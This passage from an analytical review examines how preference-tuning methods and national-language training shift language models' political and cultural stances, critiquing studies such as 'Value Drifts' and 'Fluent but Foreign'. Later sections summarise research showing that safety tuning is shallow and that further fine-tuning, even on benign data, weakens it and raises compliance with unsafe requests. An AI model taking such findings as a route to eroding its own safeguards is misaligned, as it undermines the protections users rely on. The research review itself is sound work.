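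Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting shifts as "minimal to no" drift. Their explanation is that the pairs have a small value gap, meaning that the preferred and the rejected answer take nearly the same position. They measured the gap as the distance between the stance probabilities of the two answers:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\big(p(s \mid y_w) - p(s \mid y_l)\big)^2}$$

The distance is 0 if both answers take the same stance and about 1.41 if one fully supports the topic and the other fully opposes it. Most pairs in both datasets had a distance close to 0, and their answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

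Pairs in which both answers take the same position teach a model little about values. If both favour looser immigration rules, the push towards the preferred answer and the push away from the rejected one largely cancel out on that position, and the model learns mainly from the difference in style.

But "minimal" understates some of the results. In the table for UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20, and DPO changed no stance by more than 0.13. In an opinion poll, a rise of 27 percentage points in support for a policy would be considered large.

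Nearly all the increases in support came from a fall in neutral answers. UltraFeedback's ratings are based partly on helpfulness, so training on it may have made a model that had learned GPT-3.5's refusals answer more often, and those answers tended to be supportive. If so, a dataset can move a model's positions even when the answers in each pair don't take opposing positions.

### Pairs that disagree

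To test the effect of the value gap, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset using 9,453 prompts selected from the two public datasets. For each prompt, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model from Alibaba, write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They used the pairs twice, once with the supporting answers marked as preferred and once with the labels reversed.

DPO now moved the models a long way. The 3-billion-parameter Llama tuned on WildChat had given mostly neutral answers about abortion. Pairs that preferred support raised its probability of support by 0.84, and pairs that preferred opposition raised its probability of opposition by 0.90. The UltraFeedback run had used the same method and settings with more than six times as many pairs, but raised support for abortion by only 0.07, so its small effect clearly wasn't due to a lack of data.

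The table gives the average change in the probability of the stance marked as preferred in the pairs, calculated by averaging the figures for the 11 topics. Both models had first been fine-tuned on WildChat.

| Method | Llama 3 3B, pairs prefer support | Llama 3 3B, pairs prefer opposition | Qwen3 4B, pairs prefer support | Qwen3 4B, pairs prefer opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
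| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Results varied widely between topics. DPO raised Llama's support for progressive economic policy by 0.77, but its support for inclusive family values by only 0.21. The labels also fit some topics badly. When Llama was trained with DPO to oppose racism, the probability of opposition rose by 0.15 and the probability of support rose by 0.18.

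The value gap explains the DPO results well, but the SimPO and PPO results less well. With the new pairs, SimPO raised Llama's support for climate action by 0.24, about the same as the 0.27 with UltraFeedback. PPO moved positions less with the new pairs than with UltraFeedback, but the UltraFeedback runs had over six times as many training steps.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to their formulas, since PPO penalises departures from the starting model and SimPO stops when it reaches its margin. But they also used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for DPO and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for PPO and SimPO, so a weight could move about 20 times as far in each DPO step. They took these settings from earlier work as good practice, and varying SimPO's margin made little difference. Without runs at comparable learning rates, however, no one can tell how much of DPO's advantage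 comes from the method itself.

PPO's tendency to shift values only slightly also depended on the earlier fine-tuning. In models first fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54 and opposition to religious belief by 0.50, more than DPO did. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's two Alpaca tables give identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen in every cell, which means at least one table must be wrong.

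### Anchoring to the starting model

Bhatia and colleagues noticed that DPO strengthened positions the model already leaned towards more than it reversed the others. They call this anchoring. On immigration, for example, DPO raised Llama's support by 0.53 when the pairs preferred support, and its opposition by 0.46 when they preferred opposition. (Their text gives the 0.46 as a change in support, but their table lists it under opposition.)

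They explain anchoring by saying that DPO's training signal is strongest when the starting model already finds the preferred answer likely. That doesn't follow from the DPO loss, which weights every pair equally at the start of training. Later, pairs get more weight if the model still ranks them wrongly relative to its starting point, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced the method.

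A better explanation comes from what DPO is aiming for. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the goal of earning a high reward while staying close to a reference model. Suppose $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, which reflects how strongly people prefer it. Dividing their formula for the ideal model $\pi^*$ at one answer by the same formula at the other gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}\right)$$

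The training multiplies the odds that the model started with. For example, the preference might be strong enough to multiply them by 20 in a model that can give only two answers. If the model supported immigration half the time before training, it supports it about 95% of the time afterward. If it opposed immigration 5% of the time, it ends at about 51%, and if it started at 1%, it ends at only 17%. The multiplier is the same in all three cases, but a position that was rare at the start remains less common at the end.

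In the averages over all 11 topics, only Qwen shows the pattern clearly. DPO moved it 0.44 towards support and 0.23 towards opposition. Llama moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support, perhaps partly because it had less room to gain support. Training on pairs favouring opposition lowered its support for climate action by 0.40, so it started with at least 0.40 and could have gained at most 0.60. On abortion, it moved almost all the way in either direction. Anchoring therefore seems to be a real tendency that a wide value gap can overcome, at least in models that start out neutral.

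### Which way does $\beta$ work?

In DPO, the setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the tuned model close to the starting model. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point and a larger one allows bigger shifts, and they report an experiment with different values of $\beta$ whose results are consistent with this.

The formula above implies the opposite. Doubling $\beta$ halves the exponent, so a multiplier of 20 shrinks to about 4.5, and a model that opposed immigration 5% of the time before tuning does so 19% of the time afterward, instead of 51%. Bhatia and colleagues themselves say that in PPO a large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, and Rafailov and colleagues use the same symbol for the same penalty in deriving DPO. Kim and colleagues' trials with different values of $\beta$ also fit the formula.

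Other researchers share the reading in *Value Drifts*. For example, *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes choosing a separate $\beta$ for each preference pair, describes a larger $\beta$ as "enforcing stronger updates".

A possible source of the confusion is that $\beta$ does two jobs. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that it also multiplies the size of each training step. The push on a pair is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer. If training in effect stops once the push falls below some small threshold $\tau$, the model ends up at

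$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

For any $\beta$ up to $2\tau$, the push is too weak from the start to move the model. As $\beta$ rises further, the shift $m^*$ grows to a peak at about $4.6\tau$ and then shrinks. Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ at about 0.0006 for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. With that $\tau$, $m^*$ is zero at $\beta = 0.001$, about 460 at 0.003 and about 50 at 0.1.

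A smaller $\beta$ can hold a model back, but in Kruzhilov's runs this happened only well below 0.1, the standard value in *Value Drifts*. The threshold could be higher in a different setup. A short run might also end before the push has eased, in which case a larger $\beta$ could move the model further by pushing harder. The runs with synthetic pairs lasted only about 890 steps. However, common training algorithms such as Adam cancel much of the effect of $\beta$ on step size. Kruzhilov's theory is therefore a possible but unconfirmed explanation of the result in *Value Drifts*.

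Given this disagreement, a developer who raises $\beta$ to get a bigger change in values, as *Value Drifts* recommends, may well get a smaller one. It is safer to try several settings of $\beta$ and measure the model's stances at each.

### Do new positions spread beyond the training questions?

The shifts in *Value Drifts* appeared on questions that were not in the training data, since the test questions came from PRISM and the training prompts from other collections. But the synthetic pairs covered all 11 topics in the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model tuned only on abortion and immigration would also change its answers about religion.

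Other work suggests that this depends on how closely the topics are related. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) studies models trained to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. The models matched opinions reasonably well on new questions in the same domain, but on other topics the match depended on how strongly the topics were correlated. On a different kind of task, the models' answers changed unpredictably.

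A small experiment tested a much weaker connection. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer southern ones. The first was expected to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The two copies gave similar answers to most of the nine political questions, which were chosen in advance and answered on a scale from 0 to 9, and showed no clear lean. However, both occasionally gave radical answers.

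Tuning can also change more than the developer intended. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how training a model to follow one value affects its behaviour on others, using 66 values that AI developers want their models to have. The model's internal activity while it applied a value predicted these side effects much better than a written description of the value did. A ministry may therefore be unable to predict what else will change from the wording of the value it wants, even if it words that value carefully. The Polish model that Czolgowski and Iyasele tuned on survey answers had a similar problem with its answers for other countries.

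A model may also answer surveys differently without behaving differently. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) tests for both, first with survey questions the tuned model hasn't seen and then with situations outside the survey format. Most of the evidence on national values comes only from the first kind of test.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* reports a more encouraging result for character traits. Researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing the traits they wanted, then on artificial conversations in which Gemini displayed them. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike those in the training data, so the effects of this kind of tuning are not always narrow. But Google considers those traits positive, and a contested position on religion or a border might not spread as easily.

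### How easily does later training undo the change?

In *Value Drifts*, supervised fine-tuning on WildChat raised Llama's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. DPO with the synthetic pairs then lowered it by 0.51 when the preferred responses supported immigration and by 0.40 when they opposed it. Fewer than 10,000 pairs thus erased a stance that the model had learned from over 250,000 conversations. A government's own value tuning could presumably be undone the same way if someone later trained the model on pairs that took the other side.

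Training for an unrelated purpose may do much less damage. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on models that were trained for safety first and helpfulness second. It measures how much of the safety gain survived as

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{help}}}$$

where $S_{\text{both}}$ is the safety score after both stages, and $S_{\text{safe}}$ and $S_{\text{help}}$ are the scores after only one of them. A value of 1 means that the second stage had no effect on safety, and 0 means that it removed the whole gain. The average was 0.84. In the opposite order, safety training almost completely overrode the earlier gains in helpfulness, so persistence isn't a general property of whatever comes first.

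*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) suggests that old positions may survive inside a tuned model. Tam compared the untuned Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's instruction-tuned version. When asked to continue "Medicare for All would", the untuned model wrote that it would be a disaster, while the tuned one described the policy neutrally. On abortion, the untuned model leaned left, calling access a right.

Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's internal states that separates Republican from Democratic text. Across 84 prompts, scores along this direction ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the untuned model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the tuned model. Tuning narrowed this range, but the direction still separated the parties. Tam concludes that Meta's training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's answers without removing it.

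The direction came from the tuned model, so the untuned model's scores can't be read simply as left or right. The study also covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and one kind of value, political neutrality. Still, its result resembles the suppression that Luo and colleagues saw in their small language models. A position that tuning has only suppressed is probably easier to bring back than one the model never had.

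### The opening words

Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves later predictions close to those of the untuned model, according to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026).

Preference data in general may encourage something similar. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that the features that distinguish good answers from bad ones often appear near the beginning. Models trained with DPO on shortened answers did as well as or better than models trained on full ones. The researchers warn that this may improve scores without bringing a model closer to human values.

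When a model answers a question such as whether to restrict immigration, its first sentence often states a position, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from it. A change near the beginning could therefore alter the whole answer. In *Value Drifts*, GPT-4o judged answers of up to 256 tokens, so the measured shifts probably went beyond the first few words. Those scores don't cover whether a new position would last through a long conversation.

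### Which of these limits involve forgetting?

A small value gap is a property of the data, unrelated to forgetting, and a developer can fix it by writing pairs whose two responses disagree. Data that barely changes a model's values can still damage its abilities. Kim and colleagues' harmlessness pairs lowered Llama's general ability, and if those pairs resembled the ones in HH-RLHF, they probably changed its positions very little. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found a large change on contested topics with almost no loss of general competence.

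How far a new position spreads to other topics depends on how the model connects them. This is separate from loss of ability. If the change mainly affects the opening words of the model's answers, the model has kept most of its earlier predictions and so has forgotten little.

After a developer reverses a model's position, later training can make the model forget the new one, much as it can make a model forget mathematics or English. This limits how long a value change lasts, but not how large it can be.

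Anchoring is the restraint most closely tied to lost ability. The settings that keep a model near its starting point preserve both its old positions and its old skills, so a developer who loosens them to change its values more also risks more forgetting. The trade-off isn't fixed, however, since Kim and colleagues improved it by selecting their pairs.

*Value Drifts* could have measured how general ability changes as a model's moral and political positions shift, but its statement about general ability appears with the supervised fine-tuning runs. Bhatia and colleagues report no ability scores for the DPO runs that moved stances on abortion by 0.84 and 0.90. They have released their data and code, so another team could repeat those runs and test every saved copy of the model on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.

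## Does training on a country's language bring its values?

Value tuning changes a model's positions on purpose. The people running many national projects also hope that a model trained on billions of words of Hindi or Arabic will indirectly pick up the outlook of the people who wrote them. This is plausible, because a model learns its positions from text, and Hindi newspapers and forums presumably discuss marriage or the army differently from American ones. If a model can learn a country's values only from local text, the two costs of localization can't be separated.

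A controlled test would take two copies of one base model and train only one of them on billions of tokens of local text. Researchers would then give both copies the same tuning and compare their answers with a national survey. The main studies compare finished models instead, so any difference they find has several possible causes.

### Six Indian models and the Indian public

The most detailed of these comparisons is *Fluent but Foreign*. Agarwal and colleagues tested six models built for India (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, AryaBhatta and Gajendra, with 7 to 24 billion parameters) and six global ones (GPT-4o, Mistral Small 3.1, Aya, Gemma and two versions of Llama). They used four tasks:

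- Ten questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important God is in the respondent's life. The answers place a country or a model on a two-dimensional cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.
- 94 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's international polls, chosen because Indians and Americans answer them differently.
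- 66 multiple-choice questions about customs, 46 of them Indian and 20 American.
- Etiquette stories from NormAd, the collection that Adilazuarda and colleagues used for training. Here the model must judge whether a character behaved acceptably.

Agarwal and colleagues measured each model's straight-line distance from India on the cultural map and compared it with the distance between India and the United States. With default prompts, which were in English and didn't mention India, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States was, so the average American's answers would have been a better guess at Indian values than any Indian model's. When the prompt told the models to answer as an average Indian, the global models moved about 20% closer to India and the Indian models only about 6%. Under some prompts, Sarvam-M was closer to India than the United States is, but the Mistral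 model it started from was closer still.

For the opinion questions, they compared the spread of a model's answers, $Q$, with the spread of a country's answers, $P$:

$$\text{Sim}(P,Q) = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

KL is the same measure of difference that Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting. The similarity is 1 when the two spreads match exactly. A model's lean on a question is then

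$$\text{nCAD} = \frac{\text{Sim}(\text{model},\text{India}) - \text{Sim}(\text{model},\text{US})}{1 - \text{Sim}(\text{India},\text{US})}$$

The square root in the first formula is a true distance, so a model's distances to the two countries can differ by at most the distance between the countries. Dividing the difference by the distance between the countries gives a score from −1 (as American as possible) to +1 (as Indian as possible).

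Sarvam-M scored −0.22, a 22% lean towards American opinion. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned significantly towards the United States, and the other three Indian models scored near zero. No model leaned significantly towards India.

### Closer to both countries at once

Agarwal and colleagues point out that Sarvam-M leans further towards the United States than its base model does, though the difference is small. The raw similarity scores in their appendix contain information that the lean leaves out. The table gives these scores, and accuracy on the questions about Indian customs, for the four Indian models that the paper pairs with a base model.

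| Indian model (base) | Similarity to India, base | Similarity to India, Indian model | Similarity to US, base | Similarity to US, Indian model | Indian customs, base | Indian customs, Indian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gajendra (Llama 2 7B) | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Airavata (Llama 2 7B) | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| AryaBhatta (Gemma 7B) | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
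| Sarvam-M (Mistral Small 3.1) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

All four Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than their base models were. They were also closer to American opinion, and in Sarvam-M the two gains were almost equal. In the other three, the lean towards American opinion shrank or disappeared.

This could mean that Indian training brought some Indian values, but a model can also score as more similar to India simply by having no clear view. When pollsters asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, Indians were divided, with 30% saying "very good", 17% saying "very bad" and 19% not answering. Among Americans, 63% said "very bad". A model with no view, giving equal probability to all five recorded responses, would score about 0.9 for similarity to India on this question and about 0.5 for similarity to the United States (using base-2 logarithms).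 Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, which results in scores of about 0.2 for India and 0.6 for the United States.

A model with no firm views can therefore appear to hold Indian views on such questions. Airavata may be such a model, because its average similarity to both countries stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 under all four kinds of prompt. The opinion scores alone can't distinguish a model that has learned Indian views from one that has become less sure of any view.

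On the knowledge questions about Indian customs, Sarvam-M answered 79% correctly and its base model answered 81%. Agarwal and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but two points on 46 questions is about one question. The difference can be significant only if the test counts the 120 repeated answers to each question as separate evidence.

Sarvam-M's loss on etiquette was much larger. When the prompt named only the country, its accuracy on Indian stories was 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while its base model scored 61%. When the prompt stated the relevant rule, Sarvam-M still scored lower than its base, with 64% against 78% on Indian stories and 77% against 88% on American ones. Sarvam-M was therefore worse than its base at applying a stated rule, so at least part of its loss has little to do with India.

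Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether this affects ordinary use. They had 115 Indians write short essays, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. For favourite foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. Telling the model that its user was Indian made every first suggestion Indian, but the descriptions stayed generic.

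### How much Hindi had the models been trained on?

These results count against language training as a source of values only if the models had a lot of it. That is doubtful for Sarvam-M, which supplies most of the paper's examples, because Sarvam AI lists no continued pretraining among the model's training steps.

The Nanda family of Hindi models is the clearest case of heavy language training. Joshi, Gosal and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining on a corpus of 65 billion tokens, which included Hindi in Latin script and Hindi mixed with English. They matched the Hindi with an equal amount of English. Their training method, Llama Pro, inserts new layers and trains only those.

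Agarwal and colleagues don't compare Nanda with its base, a Llama 3 model, but they do test Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later relative. Llama 3.1 was 0.14 closer to American opinion than to Indian opinion, and Nanda was 0.07 closer. On questions about customs, Llama 3.1 got 73% of the Indian ones and 86% of the American ones right, while Nanda got 61% and 76%. If the two Llamas are similar enough to stand in for each other, training on 65 billion tokens of Hindi was associated with half the lean toward American opinion and with scores 10 to 12 points lower on both countries' customs. But the models also differ in their tuning, and a vaguer model would show the same pattern.

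Airavata and Gajendra probably had some continued pretraining as well. The paper gives Llama 2 7B as the base for both, but there was likely an intermediate model, OpenHathi. Sarvam AI (2023) built OpenHathi from Llama 2 7B by enlarging its vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens and training it first with translation. The model's download page, Sarvam AI's *OpenHathi 7B Hi v0.1 Base*, recommends fine-tuning it before use. *IndicLLM Suite*, a page from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, lists OpenHathi as a base model and Airavata and Gajendra as chat models. According to the page, such models are usually built by extending the tokenizer and then doing one or more rounds of continued pretraining.

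According to Agarwal and colleagues, an Indian company seems to have built Krutrim-2 from scratch, so there is no foreign base model to compare it with. For AryaBhatta, they name Gemma 7B as the base model but say little about the training.

The study therefore measures what Indian developers had achieved by 2025 with whatever methods they chose. It refutes the assumption that a model sold as Indian must hold Indian views. But it is a weak test of heavy language training, because the most prominent model apparently had no such training, and the model with the best-documented training run has no before-and-after comparison.

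The mismatch between tuned and untuned bases can also affect Indian models other than Sarvam-M. Agarwal and colleagues defend using tuned bases by arguing that instruction tuning teaches a model to follow tasks and adds no new facts. That is a fair defence for the questions on customs but not for the opinion questions, because Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data can set a model's stance.

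### Is scarce text to blame?

Agarwal and colleagues hypothesize that their result comes from a shortage of culturally grounded data, especially for pretraining. They reason that Western internet users wrote most of the text that foreign companies use for pretraining, and that adding a small amount of Indian text can't offset it. In support, they report that the developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Indian languages and used little original Hindi. One original Hindi source was a set of about 6,000 WikiHow articles.

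The experiments don't test this hypothesis. A test would vary the amount of original Indian text and hold the rest of the training constant, but the twelve models differ in size, base, tuning data and language mix all at once. Two models the paper discusses fit the hypothesis poorly. Krutrim-2 did not inherit a Western company's pretraining, and Aya's developers used a large, truly multilingual corpus, yet both models leaned clearly towards American opinion. They don't refute the hypothesis, because both might still have learned from mostly Western text.

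The translated instructions could explain the results equally well. An American question-and-answer pair translated into Hindi still has American content. If tuning sets much of a model's outlook, such data could keep that outlook American however much Hindi the model had read before. Money would then be better spent on writing a few thousand good examples than on collecting the billions of tokens of original text that the other explanation calls for.

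### Language skill and cultural fit

If learning a language brought its speakers' values, models that are better at Danish should also be closer to Danish opinion. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They used Google's Gemma in three sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three successive OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

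They avoided asking the models for their own opinions. Each prompt asked a model to imagine surveying a group of random people on a topic and to write down their answers. The language of the prompt was the only hint of a country. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined answer as for or against, and the researchers correlated the share in favour on each topic with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. That correlation is the model's cultural alignment, $\text{CA}$. Their regression can be written as

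$$\text{CA}_i = \alpha_{j[i]} + \beta_1 C_i + \beta_{f,l}\, B_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\alpha_{j[i]}$ is a separate baseline for each model, $C_i$ is how consistently the model answers when asked about the same topic again, and $B_i$ is its score on benchmarks in the language. The slope $\beta_{f,l}$ can differ for each family $f$ and language $l$, so the regression can show that skill goes with alignment in one family and not in the other.

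In the Gemma family, better language skill went with closer alignment with local values in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, it went with significantly closer alignment only in English (slope 0.11). The slope was indistinguishable from zero in Danish and Portuguese, and significantly negative in Dutch (−0.19). Consistency mattered more than language skill, with a coefficient of 0.62. The best alignment scores were only around 0.4.

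Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that better language skill helps a model understand the task and express what it knows about a culture up to some threshold, beyond which other influences matter more. The smaller Gemma models would be below the threshold and the OpenAI models above it. This is possible, but each slope is based on only three models. Anything else that changed as Gemma got bigger, or as OpenAI revised its products, could have produced the same slopes.

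The researchers also checked whether the models matched Americans' survey answers better than those from the countries where each language is native. All six did in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Danish and Dutch are the clearest tests because each is spoken mainly in one country, and their results differed. National differences are also small on this measure. The survey answers of most pairs of countries have a correlation between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that fits Danes well will fit Americans fairly well too.

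None of these models had been trained further on Danish or Dutch for a national project. The study shows that language skill and local values don't always go together, but it can't show how training on billions more tokens of Danish would have affected the models' values.

### Do models take after the country that built them?

Other research examines whether a model's values come from its maker. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) compared two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B) with two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B). They asked each model, in English and in Chinese, whether it agreed with 281 statements from the debate website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They scored the answers on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, which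 include individualism and acceptance of hierarchy.

The American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, and the Chinese models tended to disagree. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people do. Switching the prompt language changed few of the scores significantly. Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the country where they were developed, and they think tuning is a more likely cause than pretraining.

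The main comparison uses only the statements on which the two groups disagreed and stretches the scores to fit the human scale. Choosing statements this way guarantees a gap, though not one that matches the human gap on every dimension. When all the statements are included, the pattern is much weaker. DeepSeek accepted hierarchy less than people in China do and was the most indulgent of the four models. In the average scores for English prompts, each Chinese model is closer to one of the American models than to the other Chinese model on all six dimensions. On long-term orientation, Qwen and GPT both score 0.18, and DeepSeek and Llama both score 1.09.

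With two models per country, a difference between companies can easily look like a difference between nations. The four tested models also labelled the statements, and no Chinese speaker checked the translations from Google Translate. Poor translations could obscure the effect of prompt language.

A year earlier, in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested five American and five Chinese models on the values of 20 countries, and both groups matched American values better than Chinese ones. The Chinese models matched American values better than the American models did, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese.

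They measured fit with a ratio. Let $G_d$ be a country's survey score on Hofstede's dimension $d$, $\bar{G}_d$ the average over all countries, and $D$ the average gap between the model's scores and the country's:

$$\text{deviation ratio} = \frac{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d}\left|G_d - \bar{G}_d\right|}{D}$$

The numerator is how unusual the country is, so a model scores higher for getting an unusual country right. Without it, countries near the world average would look well understood because the models tended to give moderate answers for every country. If $D$ averages the gaps in the same way, a model that gave the world average for every country would score 1. The United States scored 1.99 and China 0.87. Five of the 20 countries scored above 1, so for the other 15 the world average would have been more accurate than the models' answers.

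Negru and colleagues asked models for their own verdict on a statement, while Sukiennik and colleagues told each model to play an average person from a named country. Both results can be true, because a model could take a Chinese position by default and still be better at imitating Americans, about whom it has probably seen far more text. But the evidence for national defaults is much thinner, since it rests on two models per country and a selected set of statements.

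For a government, the more important disagreement is about causes. Sukiennik and colleagues found that fit rises with the share of web content in a country's main language, which points to pretraining. They acknowledge that the United States is far ahead of every other country on both measures, so much of the correlation depends on one country. Negru and colleagues favour tuning as the explanation because developers are unlikely to manipulate web-scale text much. Neither team changed how any model was trained, so both explanations remain guesses.

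### Local language, local content

Training experiments are better suited to the question, though the best-controlled one used a small, old model. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) took mT5, a Google model from 2021, mostly in its 300-million-parameter version, and trained it further on 2,000 or 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran. The sentences were the same in Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian, so any difference between those runs had to come from the language, not the content. The researchers then tested the model's values in 13 languages with 237 fill-in-the-blank survey questions, such as whether it is important or unimportant to do interesting work.

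Training on just 2,000 sentences changed between 7% and 43% of the answers, depending on the text and the language. Religious texts changed slightly more answers than Wikipedia and news articles did. The same answers tended to change whatever text the model was trained on, and on average only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. Choenni and colleagues conclude that the amount of text mattered more than its language or source. Some runs moved the model closer to the survey results, and the effect varied a great deal between test languages.

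Many of these changes may have occurred because training disturbed such a small model enough to flip its least stable answers. That would explain why neutral Reuters news reports changed at least as many answers as more partisan sources did. It would also mean that a shift in survey answers after language training isn't enough to show that the model has absorbed anyone's values.

Several studies report that text in a country's main language improves cultural fit. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) cites three from 2023 and 2024, and notes that most such work tests whether models can reproduce survey answers. It also describes how the Chinese developer of DeepSeek-V2 filtered out training data that reflected specifically American views, after which the model did worse on tests of American values. In that case, selecting data by content had an effect that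 selecting it by language may not have.

Spliethöver and colleagues asked models whether a statement was a known stereotype in the United States, the Netherlands or China. Answering requires knowing a culture more than agreeing with it. The models called almost everything a stereotype. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 13% of the statements that are not known stereotypes in the United States. Non-English prompts generally helped, and further instruction tuning reduced the false alarms.

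However, performance rose and fell as the researchers increased the tuning data from 10,000 to 200,000 Dutch conversations. Those conversations were a Dutch re-creation of an English dataset, much like the translated instructions used for several of the Indian models, so adding more of them gave the models more Dutch text but not necessarily anything about the Netherlands.

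## Can language training limit value change after all?

A national project that wants both a local language and local values often has to train one model for both, and the language training could interfere with the value tuning. The strongest case that the two are linked has three parts. Language training may undo some of the model's earlier tuning, or weaken the skills that later tuning depends on. If the developer will accept only a limited loss of ability, language training may cause all of that loss and leave no room for value tuning that would add to it. And if lasting value change needs text on the scale of pretraining, it becomes expensive in the same way as language training.

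### Training a tuned model on a new language

*Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li and Lee, 2024) was an early test of how further language training damages earlier tuning. Li and Lee took Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had already tuned on example answers and human preferences, and continued its pretraining on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. The model kept its knowledge. Its MMLU score rose from 46.6% to 49.1%, and its scores on two English common-sense tests fell by less than 2 points.

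The effects of Meta's tuning survived less well. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the untuned Llama scored 39.0 and the tuned one 44.6. After the Chinese training, the tuned model scored 40.2, losing nearly four fifths of the gain. Its toxicity score on Chinese prompts rose from 0.22 to 5.74, still below the untuned model's 24.80.

The toxicity scores are hard to compare, because Meta's model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, while the retrained one answered 83.5% of them in Chinese. Meta's tuning may never have worked well in Chinese. Li and Lee also tried gentler training. One LoRA run kept toxicity at 0.79, but the model answered only 29% of Chinese prompts in Chinese. With a learning rate ten times higher, it answered 91% in Chinese, but its toxicity rose to 7.97.

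Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, saw similar damage in a newer model, but only at the smaller of two sizes. They trained Llama 3.1 Instruct on 3.5 billion tokens of Basque text together with English instructions, then measured how often it complied with unsafe requests. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 4% to 16% in English and from 8% to 24% in Basque. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it fell in both languages. All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests a test of only about 25 unsafe prompts, so the English rise may amount to three more unsafe answers. Scores on a test of social bias moved by less than a point.

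Even harmless training can weaken a model's safety tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), a paper on preserving safety tuning, treats the problem as forgetting and suggests that new training disturbs the weights on which safe behaviour depends. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which tuning on new or invented languages weakened safety even though all the examples were benign.

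These experiments concern safety and truthfulness, but developers tune moral and political positions by the same methods, so those positions would probably fade too. That is a good reason to do value tuning last. It would limit how far values can change only if language training also made the model harder to tune afterwards.

### Tuning a model after language training

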